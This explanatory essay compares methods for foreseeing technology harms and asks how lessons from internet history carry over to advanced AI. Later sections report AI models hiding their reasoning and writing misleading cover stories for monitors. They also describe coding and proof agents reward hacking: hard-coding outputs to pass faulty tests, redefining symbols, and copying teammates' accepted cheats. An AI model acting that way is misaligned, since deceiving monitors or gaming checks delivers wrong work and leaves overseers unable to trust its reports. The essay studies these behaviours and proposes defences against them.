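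The percentages also measure how many experts agreed with a statement, not how likely it is to be true. If 81 of 100 experts each think a statement is slightly more likely than not, 81 percent will agree with it, although none of them is confident.

The most useful part of the review is an admission by Jamais Cascio, a futurist at the Institute for the Future, which had carried out the 1982 videotex study. In 2020, Cascio, who had argued against Carr in 2009, said that the internet's effect on emotion was "something I entirely missed", and that it was not on most futurists' radar. He explained that they had treated the internet as a technology of the mind and then assumed that "mind" meant intelligence. Elon and Pew had made the same assumption when they wrote the statement, so the experts could vote only on whether the internet would make people smarter, and not on a more important question,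 whether it would make them angry.

Boese had come closer in 2007 or 2008, when she predicted in a written comment "greater polarization of extremes, and less of the middle", because extremists could find support online that they lacked in daily life. She had studied online communities for her doctorate in the 1990s, and had seen members withdraw into like-minded groups and then return to argue with outsiders, which made their positions more extreme. American politics did become more hostile, though the evidence that the internet was the main cause is weak. Boese also did not foresee the effect of algorithmic feeds. She later said that algorithmic personalization was not yet a powerful social force when she wrote, and that she was greatly surprised when the split she had seen online spread to face-to-face life.

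A canvassing of experts could have caught some of these harms in the experts' comments, but not in the percentages. Elon University and the Pew Research Center would have needed to ask experts which harms worried them, then look into the unusual answers instead of counting the common ones.

### Delphi surveys

According to the National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), RAND developed the Delphi survey in the 1950s and 1960s to correct weaknesses in forecasts by expert panels. The experts answer anonymously, so nobody has to defer to the most famous expert.

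RAND's 1964 Delphi study supplied nearly all of the expert opinions that Mullins checked, so the 16 percent is essentially that study's score. The events that did occur came about six years earlier than predicted on average. Part of that error comes from predictions that seem to have come true before the panel made them. The panel expected soldiers to have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, but the US Army had introduced the bazooka in 1942.

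An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen and numerical methods were best at predicting when. The long-range data don't support the finding about experts. After Mullins removed a few extreme cases, only 19 of 58 expert forecasts had come true at any date, compared with 52 of 78 forecasts from numerical trends.

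A Delphi survey could have identified junk mail as a harm, though Baran's panel considered it in 1971 only as a service to sell. If Baran had asked how someone might abuse each of the thirty services, the panel could probably have described spam and several kinds of fraud. But a survey that reports only the middle of the group's answers would have hidden the view of a lone dissenter like Lauren Weinstein, who was right about why videotex would not sell.

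### Technology assessment

A technology assessment can use any of the other methods, but it must look for consequences. That is why the videotex team found harms that Baran's survey had not. No one seems to have scored technology assessments as a group, so we can't assume the team's good record on privacy is typical.

The same approach would have worked on social networks. When Facebook launched its News Feed in 2006, an assessor who asked what the company's advertisers would want could have foreseen a feed that people find hard to leave. But Congress had closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, just as businesses were moving onto the web.

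In *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, Andrews examined whether foresight methods could have helped in four cases: CFC refrigerants, drones, thalidomide and Facebook's News Feed. Analogies had some value for the News Feed, because people had compared social media to the printing press and expected it to do both good and harm. They failed badly for thalidomide, because animal tests showed none of the birth defects it caused in humans.

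Predictions from established science tended to come too late. Companies were making CFCs on an industrial scale by the late 1930s, but chemists did not work out until 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. Discussion between people with different knowledge worked better. In the United States, a chemist, a pharmacologist and a medical officer reviewed the data on thalidomide. None was satisfied, and approval was delayed until the application was withdrawn. Four famous disasters are a small and unrepresentative sample, and Andrews calls the findings suggestive. But they fit the videotex case, in which Weinstein, an outsider, spotted problems that the team had missed.

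### Scenario studies

Writing a story about the future forces the author to decide who uses a technology, for how long and with what result. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether reading stories helps people think of harms. Privacy and well-being made up 79.1 percent of the answers from people who had not read any stories. Those who had read stories spread their answers more evenly over 17 types of harm. The experiment measured the variety of the answers rather than their accuracy, since nobody yet knows which of the harms will occur.

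In CASMI's *Suite of Approaches That Can Be Applied to Uncover Possible Harm*, the computer scientist Kristian Hammond suggests asking a product's likely users to write the scenarios, because they know the setting. He also suggests changing one assumption about the business and seeing what follows. For example, if Facebook charged a subscription, it would have no reason to keep people on the site all day. Anyone could have tried this in 2006, and it points to the harm that the builders of recommender systems missed.

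A third suggestion is to look up what went wrong with similar products. *RiskLens* (2026) describes a tool called Farsight, which finds reports of past incidents relevant to what a developer is building. Looking up past incidents helps prevent repeats but can't reveal a harm that has never happened.

Scenarios are well suited to harms that build up slowly, because anyone who writes a story about a lonely user talking to a chatbot every night for six months has to decide how that user ends up. The method's 30 percent score is a little unfair, because many scenarios are meant to explore a possibility rather than predict it. The score is still a good reason not to treat a vivid story as a likely one. For example, the workshop that foresaw fraud by video call also imagined an assassin's bomb in a cleaning robot.

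### Economic and network models

A formal model derives consequences from stated assumptions. Of all the methods here, it shows most clearly when a harm will *not* occur. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson used a model to specify the condition under which echo chambers would form, and W. Brian Arthur's work similarly gave regulators a list of things to look for in a new market.

Mullins's 38 percent figure for models is weak evidence about models like Arthur's. Most of the forecasts behind that figure came from large simulations of the world's economy, population and resources, which need dozens of estimated inputs, while Arthur's basic model needs only a few.

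A small model could also have predicted that ranked feeds would change what people write. The designers of GroupLens reasoned in 1994 that authors would respond to a recommender system, and by 2006 Facebook had good reason to apply the same argument to clicks instead of ratings.

### Forecasting tournaments and the Brier score

In a forecasting tournament, people estimate the probability that events will happen by a set date, and the organizers score the estimates afterwards. A common measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1.

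In 2022, for example, forecasters estimated the chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. A forecast of 8.6 percent would therefore score (0.086 − 1)², or about 0.84, while 2.3 percent would score about 0.95 and 50 percent would score 0.25. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so over many questions forecasters do best by reporting what they really believe.

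The 8.6 and 2.3 percent are real forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests, made predictions over four months and tried to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the first 38 of the 172 questions to be settled. On AI, both groups had expected much slower progress than occurred:

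| Result that AI systems achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts look better here, but over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, but the actual price was $7.50.

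Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the trend rule either. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Someone who assumed no change would also have been right to reject Metcalfe's prediction that the internet would collapse, but would have missed every harm in the table at the start of this section.

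Forecasters who were accurate on short-term questions held much the same range of opinions about the risk of human extinction as those who were inaccurate. Short-term accuracy therefore didn't show whose long-term views to trust, as the organizers had hoped it would.

Forecasts have been tested over longer periods, but not forecasts about technology. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, checked forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists were more accurate than generalists about which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not about which borders would change.

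A forecasting tournament would have been useful against false alarms with dates, such as Metcalfe's. It could have done little about ranked feeds, because somebody has to think of a harm before anyone can write a question about it. Tournament scoring also penalizes successful warnings, since a forecaster who gives a harm a 60 percent chance loses points if people prevent it. *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction* (Katzman, Dillahunt and Green, 2025) argues for this reason that developers should be judged on what they did about a possible harm, not on whether their prediction came true. Organizers could partly solve the problem by asking what will happen if nobody acts, but they could score that question only if nobody did.

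### Trials and monitoring after release

A trial measures an effect instead of predicting it. Drug companies test a new drug on animals, then on a few volunteers, then on many, and keep watching for problems once doctors prescribe it. Social media companies, according to Andrews, run local trials only to confirm that a product works. Testing did not reveal the harm in advance in any of the four cases, and Andrews asks whether testing for social harm is infeasible or just a low priority. Facebook's 2012 experiment on users' emotions suggests that such testing was feasible.

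Of the harms in this section's first table, trials would have been most useful for ranked feeds and agreeable chatbots, because a single company controlled each product and could compare groups of users. A trial of e-mail on ARPANET in 1975 would not have revealed spam, since the network had too few users to attract a spammer. Trials also reveal only the harms that their organizers measure, in the kinds of people they include, as thalidomide shows.

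Monitoring can catch harms that nobody predicted, provided that someone has kept good records. Scientists could confirm in 1975 that CFCs were damaging the ozone layer because they had atmospheric measurements going back to 1957, long before anyone suspected a problem. Researchers who study social media would benefit from similar records of what people saw in their feeds before 2010, but companies rarely share such data.

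### What developers overlook

Most of these methods depend on the people who build a technology to foresee its harms. Katzman and colleagues reviewed research on how computer scientists think about the effects of their work and found that many believe harm is impossible to anticipate or will happen whatever they do. Those who do try to anticipate harm often concentrate on technical errors and overlook what a system could do to society when it works properly. Ranked feeds and the flattering version of ChatGPT both did what their designers had trained them to do, so a search for errors would not have found their harms.

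*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined what developers write about risks in model cards, the documents that describe AI models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Rao and colleagues collected about 460,000 cards. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and in 52,983 of those the developers had left the template's standard text in place. After removing duplicates, Rao and colleagues had 2,672 cards to study.

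They compared these cards with a collection of 967 risks from academic frameworks and with 869 real incidents. Developers mostly wrote about bias and technical safety. Researchers wrote more about governance, effects on society and loss of human control, but those three categories together accounted for fewer than 15 percent of the incidents. Both groups paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, which were common among the incidents. However, the incidents came from news reports, and journalists are much more likely to report a fraud than a slow social change. The comparison is therefore better evidence that people underrate fraud than that researchers worry too much about effects on society.

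### Finding a harm and estimating its probability

To find possible harms, organizers need unusual ideas from people who know different things, and they can reject a bad idea in a few minutes. Estimating a harm's probability requires a precise question, figures on how often similar things have happened, and a penalty for being wrong. A scoring rule that makes people careful about probabilities gives them no reason to mention a harm that nobody asked about.

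A detailed scenario helps people prepare for a harm but makes it harder to judge how likely that harm is. The story of an employee who sends $25 million to criminals after a video call with fake colleagues shows a company exactly what to guard against. But that scenario is less likely than video-call fraud in general, because every added detail is one more thing that has to happen. Readers who judge probability by how real a story feels will think the detailed version is more likely.

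People don't seem to think of the most likely harms first. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), participants considered how AI systems might fail in everyday situations. They most often raised failures in how developers had built or tested a system, but they thought failures in how people used it were more likely. The design of the scenarios may explain part of the difference. Even so, anyone who estimated a failure's probability from how often participants raised it would have misread what they believed.

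### When a precaution is worth its cost

A precaution that costs C and would prevent a loss of L is worth taking when the probability of the harm exceeds C/L, because the expected saving is then more than the cost. If a social network can spend $2 million on a longer trial of a new feed, and the trial would prevent a $50 million loss if the feed is harmful, the trial is worth running when the probability of harm is above 2/50, or 4 percent.

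A disagreement between forecasters affects the decision only if their estimates fall on opposite sides of this threshold. Someone deciding in 2022 whether to prepare for an AI gold medal in mathematics, with the same 4 percent threshold, would have prepared on the experts' estimate of 8.6 percent but not on the superforecasters' 2.3 percent. With a threshold of 1 percent, they would have prepared on either estimate.

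Warnings can be useful even when most of them are false alarms. Suppose the company plans 100 changes to its feed, of which five are harmful, and asks a panel to review them. The panel warns about four of the five harmful changes and 19 of the 95 harmless ones. After a warning, the chance that a change is harmful is 4 in 23, or 17 percent, well above the threshold. Without a warning, it is 1 in 77, or 1.3 percent, below the threshold. The company should therefore run longer trials only after a warning.

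That changes if a false alarm costs more than the trial itself. An unnecessary trial may delay a feature that users would have liked or make staff ignore the panel next time. The last column of the table adds $10 million for each longer trial of a harmless change.

| Policy | Cost of trials | Loss from harmful changes | Total | Total with the extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never run a longer trial | $0 | $250 million | $250 million | $250 million |
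| Always run one | $200 million | $0 | $200 million | $1,150 million |
| Run one after a warning | $46 million | $50 million | $96 million | $286 million |

With the extra cost, the company does best by ignoring the panel. Ignoring it becomes cheaper once each false alarm costs about $8 million more than the trial. But the company would do better still to have skilled forecasters check the panel's warnings before it acts. If they cut the false alarms from 19 to 5 and kept the 4 correct warnings, the total cost would fall to $118 million plus the forecasters' fees. This is the best argument for using a broad method to find harms and a strict one to estimate them.

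Under the rule, a company's threshold rises when most of the loss falls on other people. If the company would bear only $1 million of the $50 million loss, its threshold is 2 ÷ 1, or 200 percent, which no forecast can reach. Digital Equipment Corporation was in this position when it sent its mass mailing in 1978, as were the universities that neglected their passwords in 1988.

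## What carries over to advanced AI, and what does not

Legislators can give a company a reason to take a precaution by making it pay for harm to other people, or they can require the precaution, but it is hard to know when to act. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes him on a technology's early years: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is apparent, change is slow and expensive.

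The internet's history supports Collingridge's claim that a technology is hard to change late in its development. It gives less support to his claim that harms are hard to foresee early, because Willis Ware, Jon Postel and the videotex team all described harms while change was still fairly easy. The people who could act often had too little reason to. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a harsher example from another industry, in which tobacco companies learned from their own research that cigarettes caused cancer and went on selling them for decades.

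Collingridge's answer to the dilemma was to keep a technology easy to correct and to adjust the rules as evidence came in. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) suggests working out several possible futures early, including how people would respond to different regulations. But waiting for better evidence can be a mistake when failures cascade. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives the example of a flaw in a stock-trading tool that many firms use. A regulator may be able to prevent the damage by acting on thin evidence, but by the time the evidence is good, it may be too late for any intervention to work.

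### Where AI resembles social media

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue in *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* (2024) that AI shares five harmful features with social media: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopoly. The resemblance is closer for some than for others.

The internet's experience with advertising carries over fairly well to AI. Schneier and Sanders expected AI companies to face pressure to put advertisements in conversations, where a user can't easily tell whether a chatbot recommends a toaster because it is good or because the manufacturer paid. Sergey Brin and Larry Page made almost the same point about search engines in 1998. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, labeled and separate from the answers, which is also how Google began. Companies funded by subscriptions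 have less reason to hold people's attention, since a subscriber who chats all night uses more computing power without paying more. But OpenAI released the update that made GPT-4o flatter users before ChatGPT carried any advertisements, so a ban on advertising would not have prevented it.

The early predictions about personal data carry over most directly. The videotex team's reasoning from 1982 applies unchanged, because a computer that answers a request can still store it. An assistant that reads someone's mail and books their travel also needs to know far more about that person than a search engine does. Schneier and Sanders expect people to treat such an assistant as a friend and to trust its discretion when they shouldn't. They also mention demonstrations in which chatbots got people to reveal personal details by asking mundane questions.

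Lock-in is weaker for chatbots so far. Anyone can ask a rival chatbot the same question in seconds, just as people in the 1990s could easily try another search engine. But leaving gets harder as an assistant learns its user's habits, and some people have become attached to their chatbots. Schneier and Sanders therefore want rules that let people take their data to another company.

W. Brian Arthur's theory leads to a different conclusion about chatbots than about social networks. A person gains little when a friend uses the same chatbot, so the network effect that helped Facebook grow is mostly missing. Each answer also uses computing power, whereas another copy of Windows cost almost nothing to make. Large companies have an advantage in AI because a leading model and the computers to run it are expensive. Ali writes in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* that Amazon, Microsoft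 and Google control about two thirds of the market for rented computing power and are making exclusive agreements that shut out new competitors. Anyone trying to predict the next dominant company should therefore watch the data centers at least as closely as the chatbots. Ali recommends the remedies that American legislators once used on railroads, such as requiring a company to serve all customers on equal terms.

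Effects that appear only among many users were the hardest to foresee on the internet, and AI may already have produced one. Several technical systems failed within a short time in November 2026. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real Reason Why Everything Seems to Be Crashing*, Adam Segal blames people who accidentally broke things while hurrying to fix them. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Trust, but prepare*, call the failures the "first true wave of unintended consequences" of increasingly powerful AI. If Segal is right, each repair could have looked sensible to the organization making it, and a trial inside any one organization would not have revealed the combined effect.

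### Where the comparison breaks down

A ranked feed does harm by changing what people read and write, but an AI agent, a system that carries out a task with little supervision, can do harm without persuading anyone. Vykhrest, who worked on safety at TikTok, argues in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (2025) that the main difference is that social media amplified what users posted, while AI systems generate, decide and act. People forecasting internet harms could ask what users would want to do with the technology. With agents, they also have to ask what the system will do when its instructions are unclear or its task is impossible.

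AI is also changing faster. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, time horizons would more than triple during a six-month trial like the one Stray and colleagues ran on social media feeds, so the results would describe a product that its maker had probably replaced.

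METR's figures have critics. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found that the doubling time hardly changed, but that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google report about AI in their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. That is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon do a year's work unaided, but a weaker reason to think that researchers can keep up with the products.

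Even specialists struggle to forecast AI progress at this speed. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later a new model had raised it from about five hours to about 12, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecasts "already feel much too conservative". In November METR estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours. It had switched to harder tasks, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the January guess may have been better than Cotra thought in March.

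Outsiders also know less about advanced AI than they did about the early internet. Postel published his memo on junk mail, and anyone on Usenet could watch people quarrel there. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources told Mills about the companies' internal debates, and many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Unreleased models were also responsible for some of the industry's most serious incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face. Forecasters who study only public models are therefore studying less advanced systems than the ones that may be causing the harm.

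AI harms are easier to foresee than internet harms in one respect, because a company can give thousands of copies of an agent the same job under different rules in a few days, without involving human subjects. Facebook could not rerun 2012 with a different feed, and its experiments on users' emotions made people angry.

### Harms that allow no second attempt

People had time to learn how to respond to most of the internet's harms. Experts removed the Morris worm within two days, and engineers improved spam filters for years while people kept using e-mail. Whether people will have time to learn how to respond to a harm can matter more than how likely the harm is.

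Suppose a harm has a 10 percent chance of occurring and would eventually cost $200 million, but a company can prevent it now for $10 million. If the company could wait, notice the harm after $10 million of damage, and then stop it for $30 million, waiting would cost an average of $4 million (10 percent of $40 million). Waiting is then better, even though the later remedy costs three times as much as prevention. If nobody can stop the harm once it has begun, waiting would cost an average of $20 million (10 percent of $200 million), so the company should act now.

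People who fear losing control of AI think they are in the second situation. Developers check a model by testing it and by reading the reasoning it writes before acting. Both checks depend on the model not deceiving its developers. Mills reports that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for their monitors. A researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many existing safety methods would then fail. If such a model also acted against its developers and they could not shut it down, they would have no chance to correct the mistake. Some insiders think researchers can solve this, while others want companies to stop training new models.

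The internet cases can't settle this question, because none of them involved a harm of this kind. They do suggest looking for evidence in incidents that people survived and can study, such as the deceptive reasoning and the Hugging Face hack. The value of that evidence depends largely on whether stronger models fail in the same ways as today's. If they do, developers can learn from small accidents before a large one happens. If stronger models get better at hiding the same faults, a year without incidents could mean either that the faults have been fixed or that nobody can detect them.

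### Predicting, regulating and preparing

The most direct lessons from social media concern who should be in charge. *On moving fast and breaking things.. again* (Napoli and Adi, 2025) argues that governments made innovation their guiding principle, trusted companies to regulate themselves and never created a dedicated regulator, and that they risk doing the same with generative AI. Schneier and Sanders likewise call lack of regulation the biggest mistake with social media, and favor publicly built AI, antitrust action, disclosure rules and limits on advertising. A single authority with a clear rule kept advertising off ARPANET for years, which offers some support for their view. But a regulator also has to know which rule to enforce, and the Communications Decency Act shows how badly a hurried rule can turn out.

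ITIF's *Will AI Regulation "Avoid Past Mistakes" or Just Make Different Ones?* (2025) rejects the comparison, arguing that early regulation would not necessarily have produced a better internet. People still disagree about what a better internet would look like, including whether platforms should remove more posts or fewer. Congress has tried and failed for years to pass a national privacy law, although nearly everyone says they want one. ITIF also argues that nobody can predict an AI-enabled world 20 years ahead, and that governments should address only specific harms that markets handle badly.

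ITIF is right that nobody in 2004 could have described 2024 accurately. But a warning can be useful without predicting nearly that much, as the videotex team's warning about privacy shows. The advice to target specific harms is sound, but a law can be tied too closely to one technology, as the 1984 law on cable subscribers' data was.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favor preparing for AI harms over trying to predict them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they treat AI as a technology whose effects depend on how people adopt it, and recommend resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm and recover. They think drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things worse. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they add that restricting access to dangerous models is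 "brittle" because it relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defenses across society. They also warn that governments that neglect resilience now may later have to take harsher and less effective measures.

Resilience doesn't require anyone to guess the next attack. A bank that confirms every large payment by calling a known number is protected against forged letters, cloned voices and fake video calls. Resilience works well against fraud and break-ins, where defenders sometimes fail and then improve. It helps less with slow harms that nobody is measuring, and people who fear losing control of advanced AI doubt that recovery would be possible.

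In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), the philosopher Seth Lazar defends a limited kind of prediction. He takes seriously the objections that forecasts can feed companies' hype, distract from present harms, and treat a technology's effects as inevitable. He counts Cass Sunstein's and Eli Pariser's fears about echo chambers among the failures, along with predictions that AI fakes would destroy democracy. But he thinks early work is worthwhile when a technology is advancing fast, moves quickly from research to use, could turn out very well or very badly, and can still be changed by its designers. He believes AI meets all four conditions, though he calls the one about speed of use contentious. He notes that Google's ranking method took about five years to reach hundreds of millions of people, while by 2010 Facebook could deploy new research to 700 million within months.

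Lazar's remedy is to stay within what he calls the technological horizon, the range of futures that people can reasonably understand from today's AI and institutions. Within it, forecasters should ask which features of a system would make a bad outcome more likely, rather than try to predict how everything will turn out. For example, he expects AI agents to give more power to the companies that already own large platforms, but doesn't call that outcome inevitable. Luciano Floridi reasoned in much this way in 1995, as did Marshall Van Alstyne and Erik Brynjolfsson a year later, and both forecasts remain useful even where they were wrong. Lazar thinks that even AI that transforms every part of society is probably within the horizon, because he expects it to resemble current systems and to arrive in a world much like this one. That is the weakest step in his argument. The world won't be much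 like this one if AI changes institutions quickly, and outsiders can't check whether models they have never seen resemble current systems.

### How people look for AI harms now

Companies rely mainly on risk thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them promised to say in advance what level of risk they would find intolerable. Typically, a company names a dangerous ability, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon, and commits to certain protections if a model acquires it. This deals with one of Collingridge's problems, since the company decides what to do before it has a product to defend. But the same company writes the threshold, runs the test and judges the result. Thresholds also tend to cover a few catastrophic dangers, so they can miss a harm such as flattery. And a threshold that applies only at release doesn't cover a model in use inside the company. An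 Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Outside evaluators working within a company can see more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose the removal. Readers know that someone independent looked, which is more than they knew about Facebook's feed, but they can't judge the reasoning. Companies could reduce the problem by agreeing to publish the removed passages after a few years, when they would no longer help a competitor.

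Incident reports show what has already gone wrong. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, and a California law passed in 2025 gives large developers 15 days to report critical ones. Sharing such reports between companies matters too. Vykhrest recalls that platforms had no formal way to share information about terrorist content until they founded a joint forum, after years of posts by the Islamic State. Reporting suits events with a date, such as a hack, but it can miss harms that develop gradually, such as a lonely person coming to depend on a chatbot.

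The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, summarizes research for governments. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls it the most comprehensive synthesis of its kind. The first edition came out in January 2025, and its editors soon began publishing shorter updates because a year was too long to wait. The United Nations created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks a standing panel of experts for probabilities. These bodies summarize evidence or estimate the probability of events that someone has already thought of. None of them routinely takes an unusual warning, turns it into a question for forecasters, and gives the answer to someone who has to respond.

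### A worked example: cheating that spreads among AI agents

A recent set of experiments shows what that process could look like. Coding agents sometimes reward hack, which means they pass a check by exploiting a flaw in it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied whether agents learn to do this from one another, using 17 experiments and 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test. For example, the test might require 13 when the right answer was 12, and a cheating agent would add a line that gave 13 for that one input. The instructions prohibited tampering with the tests or writing code for particular inputs, and required agents to report a task they couldn't complete.

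The harm is that a team of agents delivers wrong work that passes its checks. Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. Among agents that could see a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

The record seems to lead agents to cheat in two ways. First, agents seem to treat the word "accepted" as permission. They copied the same cheat much less often when the record labeled it rejected, and adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. Second, the record seems to show agents how to cheat. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated anyway.

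Cheating also spreads more easily when more agents can see each cheat. If six honest agents see it, cheating will tend to grow as long as each is more than one-sixth likely to copy it. If a hundred see it, a chance of just over 1 percent is enough. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six others, one planted cheater raised the share of cheats on the first problem to 30 percent within a few rounds. Testing one agent at a time would not reveal this spread, just as a trial on 1 percent of Twitter's users could not reveal how authors would adapt to a ranked feed.

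These findings may not generalize. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Most of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. On a second problem in the large networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

Cases outside these experiments suggest the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a team of agents proving theorems. One discovered that it could make a theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols. The platform automatically saved every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents found the trick, and the team soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*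 reports that cheats spread in a similar way through a message board, but notes that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's design avoids this problem because the experimenter decided which agents saw a cheat.

A company can watch for several signs of cheating. Agents' work may pass the tests they can see but fail hidden ones. Agents may suddenly solve a run of hard problems after one of them succeeds. They may also mention a teammate's accepted work in their reasoning, as some of Vaid's did. Searching for copied code would be less useful, since every agent that cheated in the first experiment wrote its own code.

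Forecasters then need a question with a definite answer. For example, if a company gives 100 agents a shared record during 2027 and accepts any work that passes the visible tests, what is the probability that more than ten agents will submit work that passes only because they used a forbidden method? Forecasters should then answer the same question for a company that also uses hidden tests. The company can run the same job both ways, so organizers can score both forecasts. When people act on a warning about society, they can rarely see what would have happened if they had not.

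The threshold for action depends on the cost. Suppose hidden tests add $5,000 to a project and would prevent an outbreak of cheating that costs $100,000 to find and repair. They are worth using if the chance of an outbreak is above 5 percent. If one project in five has a faulty test, and half of those lead to an outbreak, the chance is 10 percent, so the hidden tests are worth paying for. For a team already at work, one accepted cheat is a sensible signal to pause. With one of the models, cheating rose from 9 percent when the record held no accepted cheats to 86 percent when it held one, and only to 94 percent when it held three. Warnings from honest agents also need to come early, because after a warning, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabeled cheat but 82 percent copied an accepted one.

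The company that runs the agents has to act first, because it decides which work to accept. It can withhold acceptance until the work passes hidden tests, and let honest agents challenge its decision to accept. Developers should test their models in groups as well as alone, and evaluators such as METR can check that they do. If the faulty work is an internal report, the company bears most of the loss and has enough reason to take these steps. If the agents are writing safety tests for the next model, much of the loss could fall on people outside the company, so a regulator would have to require these steps.
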